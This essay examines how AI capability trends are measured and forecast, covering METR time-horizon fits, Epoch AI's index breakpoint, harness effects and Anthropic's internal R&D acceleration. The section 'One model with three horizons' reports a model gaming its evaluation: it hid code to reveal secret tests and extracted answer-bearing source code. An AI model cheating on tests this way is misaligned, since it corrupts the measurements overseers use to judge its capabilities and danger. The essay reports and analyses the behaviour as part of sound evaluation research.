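In January 2026 METR replaced its set of tasks with a larger one, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR 2026). It tested 14 models on the new set and calculated the doubling time from three start dates. The last two columns of this table extend each result by a year, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and whose time horizon METR estimated at 320 minutes.

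| Start of the fit | Doubling time in days, old tasks | Doubling time in days, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17.4 times | 93 hours |

The same measurements can support a forecast of half a working week or of more than two weeks, depending on where the fit starts. If the horizon had always grown at one rate, changing the start date would change the estimated rate only through noise. METR's interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days since 2019 on the old tasks, and 107 to 161 days since 2023 on the new ones. These intervals do not overlap, so growth probably sped up. METR gives no interval for the fit that begins in 2024, which uses the fewest models. Starting in 2024 has the same effect as splitting the line there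 and discarding the first part, so it needs the same justification.

The new tasks also made the trend since 2023 steeper, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised those for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and accepts that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity. The estimated trend since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not retest.

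So far the measurements have not been precise enough to choose between the start dates. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the three lines predicted about 7, 8 and 10 hours. METR estimated 12 hours, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three predictions.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had published a prediction in advance. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a record of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. After the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts for 2026 much too conservative, though she did not take that figure literally. Her prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong, but the tasks could not test it. When METR added an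 early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and almost all of Cotra's range lies above that.

Wide intervals also make it easy to count a model as on trend. The original trend line predicted that the horizon would grow from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, to about 150 minutes nine months later. On the old tasks Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, nearly twice the prediction, but its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included 150, and METR described growth during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called the model an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5, with a horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was about 137 minutes, so the result was also compatible with no improvement. One of the 2025 paper's main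 authors wrote on METR's website (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

### The correction of March 2026

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fit had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less.

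This revision is sound by the standard of the corrected answer key, because METR applied it to every model and it made the recent trend slightly less steep. No model had departed from the trend, so METR was not repairing a failed forecast.

METR (2026) then published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which shows how other reasonable choices would have changed the estimates. The estimate for Opus 4.6 changed the most, because its horizon was closest to the longest tasks available.

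| Choice | 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6, in hours |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12.0 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 |
| Use only tasks that METR has not made public | 7.2 |
| Allow for errors in the human times | 7.6 |
| Use only private tasks and allow for errors | 5.3 |

In the second row, crediting the model with more successes shortens its horizon, which is an odd property of the method. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it reach 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, so the horizon falls.

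Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to 7.2 when only private tasks are counted. Almost all of the drop comes from excluding a few public tasks that ask the model to optimise a machine-learning program, at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. If time horizons double every 131 days, the drop is equivalent to about three months of progress.

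Most of the alternative curves lower the estimates of recent horizons, though the estimates generally stay within the published interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and no task is longer than about 30 hours. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models' progress in 2025 took place between one and four hours, where the original set had only 14 tasks.

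### One model with three horizons

In June 2026 the result depended on how METR treated cheating. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its usual set-up. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

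| Treatment of runs with cheating | Horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which probably understates what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the evidence from several of the longest tasks.

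Seven months after Opus 4.5, the three trend lines predicted about 11, 17 and 28 hours. If the runs in which Sol cheated count as failures, its result is almost exactly on the slowest line and below the 12 hours of Opus 4.6. If those runs are left out, its result is above all three lines, although its interval includes the two faster ones. If they count as successes, its result is far above all three. A defender of any of the three trends could therefore find a scoring rule that suited that trend.

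METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on "the long-term trend in AI capabilities", and concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. This is a reasonable use of a trend when a direct measurement fails. But later citing Sol as a model that had followed the trend would be circular, because METR's judgement was partly based on that trend.

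### The break that Epoch AI places in April 2024

Epoch AI tracks progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale using the method Ho and colleagues described in 2025. Epoch AI says it combines tests because models usually reach the ceiling of any one test within one to three years. As with IQ points, the statistical model determines what counts as an equal step on the index.

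In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI split the trend in the best score on the index at April 2024. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put growth at about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. Researchers typically place such a break by trying each possible date, fitting a line to the results on either side, and keeping the date with the smallest errors. This procedure always returns a date, even if the change was gradual. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their work assumes a single breakpoint and that real accelerations may be more continuous.

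A split line always fits at least as well as a single one, so in a separate analysis of four measures Epoch AI also tested forecasts. It fitted several kinds of curve to results from 2023 onward and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and a combined score from several mathematics tests. Across those three, two independent straight lines predicted best. The agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be, because the data come largely from the same models and the index includes mathematics tests.

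Models released after the break was published provide a better test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. From that score, a rise of 15 points a year would have brought the best score to about 166 by early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, while the old rate of 8 would have brought it to about 160. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on Astra lists a score of 167. The interval for Gemini's score is 151.5 to 158.4, but even from the top of that range the old rate predicts less than 165. A later Epoch AI analysis, which begins with the first reasoning models in September 2024, gives 14 points a year, close to the original estimate.

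The split therefore led to a prediction that could have failed but came true, so it is progressive by Lakatos's standard. One successful forecast over ten months cannot show that the slope is exactly 15.

The cause of the break is less certain than the break itself. Epoch AI says that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first reasoning model five months after the April 2024 break. The same kind of analysis on METR's time horizons puts the break in October 2024, which fits better, and finds growth 40 per cent faster afterwards. Epoch AI's later figures separate models by type instead of by date, and show models that do not reason at length gaining 6 points a year. If something had changed for the whole field in April 2024, those models should have improved faster too. Their slow growth favours reasoning as the explanation, although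 developers may also have put less effort into them once reasoning models did better.

*General capability*, an essay on what such axes measure, argues that the tests may not be independent of the models. Test-makers choose new tests by looking at what current models can and cannot do, and developers train for the tests people use. The 2024 acceleration on the index could therefore come partly from a change in that relationship. The success with Astra does not remove this doubt, because Astra's developers had the same incentives as other developers.

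Gordon Moore made a similar change to his forecast for computer chips. In 1965 he observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled about every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten years, reaching about 65,000. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years, starting around the end of the decade. Past growth had come from larger chips, finer details and layouts that wasted less space, and he argued that better layouts could save little more space. Over ten years, the revision reduced the predicted growth from about 1,000 times to 32. Chip makers roughly kept to the new pace for decades, partly because they used it to plan their products. Moore named the source of growth that was running out before the slowdown, so others could check his reason in advance, whereas Epoch AI identified a break in the trend first and then looked for the cause.

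### Counting only models that set a record

The trends from Epoch AI and METR describe the best models available. Epoch AI fits its trend to the best score on its index, and its later table labels the series of reasoning models as state of the art. Of the 33 models in METR's old data, 17 set a record when they came out, as did 11 of the 14 in the new data. METR did not retest some of the others because a model far from the frontier at release was "unlikely to change the estimated trend".

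Counting only record-setting models makes sense for tracking what the best available system can do. Developers release many small, cheap models that they never meant to set records, and including them would make the trend line depend on how many happened to come out. But the rule also excludes some evidence against the claim that performance rises with scale, because a very large model that turns out worse than an existing one never enters the fit.

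Record horizons can never fall, and a trend fitted only to records also responds poorly to a pause. If no model had beaten Opus 4.5 for a year after its release, the record should have reached 37 hours on the 131-day line, but the best model's horizon would still have been five hours. With no new record to fit, the calculated doubling time would still be 131 days. To see that the trend had failed, researchers would have to compare the line with the best model available on each date, including dates without a new record.

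Counting only record-setting models also favours lucky measurements. Suppose every model truly scores 50 on some test and the measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score would average 52.3 among 5 models, 53.1 among 10 and 53.7 among 20, so the record rises although no model is better than any other. This rise slows quickly and could not make a horizon double several times, but it could make a small advance look larger, particularly with intervals as wide as METR's.

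METR's chart also leaves out some strong models, because METR has limited staff and publishes a horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable. In August 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, and METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record. Withholding an unreliable number is better than publishing it, but the models most likely to be missing are those near the limit of what the tasks can measure, which would test the trend most severely.

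Researchers could keep the advantages of a record-only rule by adding a deadline. If the trend line has a doubling time of 131 days, for example, they could announce that the trend has failed if the best horizon does not double within 262 days, twice the expected time. They would also have to publish the list of models they intend to test, so that they could not later drop a disappointing one.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same test

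The conditions of a test can matter as much as the choice of models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that a model must solve by acting in them. The model takes the test through a harness, software that passes it the puzzle's state, records its actions and carries out its moves. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 per cent on another, the Provider Adapter. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, many researchers pointed out that rival developers could not use the software behind the higher score.

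The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had scored Claude Opus 5 at 30 per cent in July. Astra raised the best score by 33 points or by 70, depending on the harness (the software around the model). On a log-odds axis, which stretches the last few points before 100, the larger rise is more than five times the smaller one. A trend drawn through the July result and the 99.9 per cent score would mix improvements in the model and the harness.

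The higher score may be useful to someone who wants to know what a customer can achieve with Astra and OpenAI's own software, but comparing models or extending a trend requires the Standard score. A chart would be misleading if it used the neutral harness for older models and the best available one for the newest. A defender of a steep trend could also quote the lower score if the higher one was above the trend line.

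When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks with both systems, so readers can see how much of the revised trend the software might explain. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and the other three changed less in proportion. METR found that most of the change in the trend came from the new tasks and from noise. OpenAI's and the foundation's separate scores for Astra allow a similar comparison for one model, but a trend on the second harness would need scores for the earlier models too.

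### Unreleased models and open-ended tasks

In November 2026, an estimate of Anthropic's progress depended on which models were counted. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR examined data inside the company from August to October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR found an acceleration of 1.9 times since October 2025. Anthropic had previously published 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that the company has not released.

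Counting unreleased models also changes the shape of the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks this explanation fails once the internal models are added. Data from more models could distinguish the two, since a jump would raise the trend line once while an acceleration would keep widening the gap. But outsiders have few ways to check the models already counted. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

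METR also allows that growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. If so, Anthropic's progress could speed up while the whole field's stayed steady. Epoch AI's index has kept about the same slope since 2024. METR says it is sure that faster growth in compute is not the cause, and attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

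Later that month METR replaced its task set again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which follows a report in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, and some abilities continue to improve exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The Newsroom America article gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months, but METR published a figure of seven months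 in 2025, so the faster estimate has already replaced the original in some accounts of the trend.

A defender can now say that the exponential holds for tasks whose answers a program can check. This resembles the restriction of Euler's formula to "normal" solids, but METR had specified such tasks from the beginning, so the restriction was not invented for the new results. It still limits what people can infer from the trend about work in general. METR had already found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

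Naam compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI, and thinks the gap is large and growing. At 80 per cent success, he puts the task length at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes in Google's. By that standard, forecasts that convert the Epoch index into METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times too long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

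Some of the gap in level is expected, because METR's timed professionals start each task without context, and Naam reports estimates that an expert who knows the work could be up to ten times faster. The slower growth is harder to explain this way, since a constant difference in context would lower the line without flattening it. But employees may give models harder tasks as the models improve, in which case the measured horizon could stay flat while ability rose. OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same sample of past requests and having staff judge the results without knowing which model produced them.
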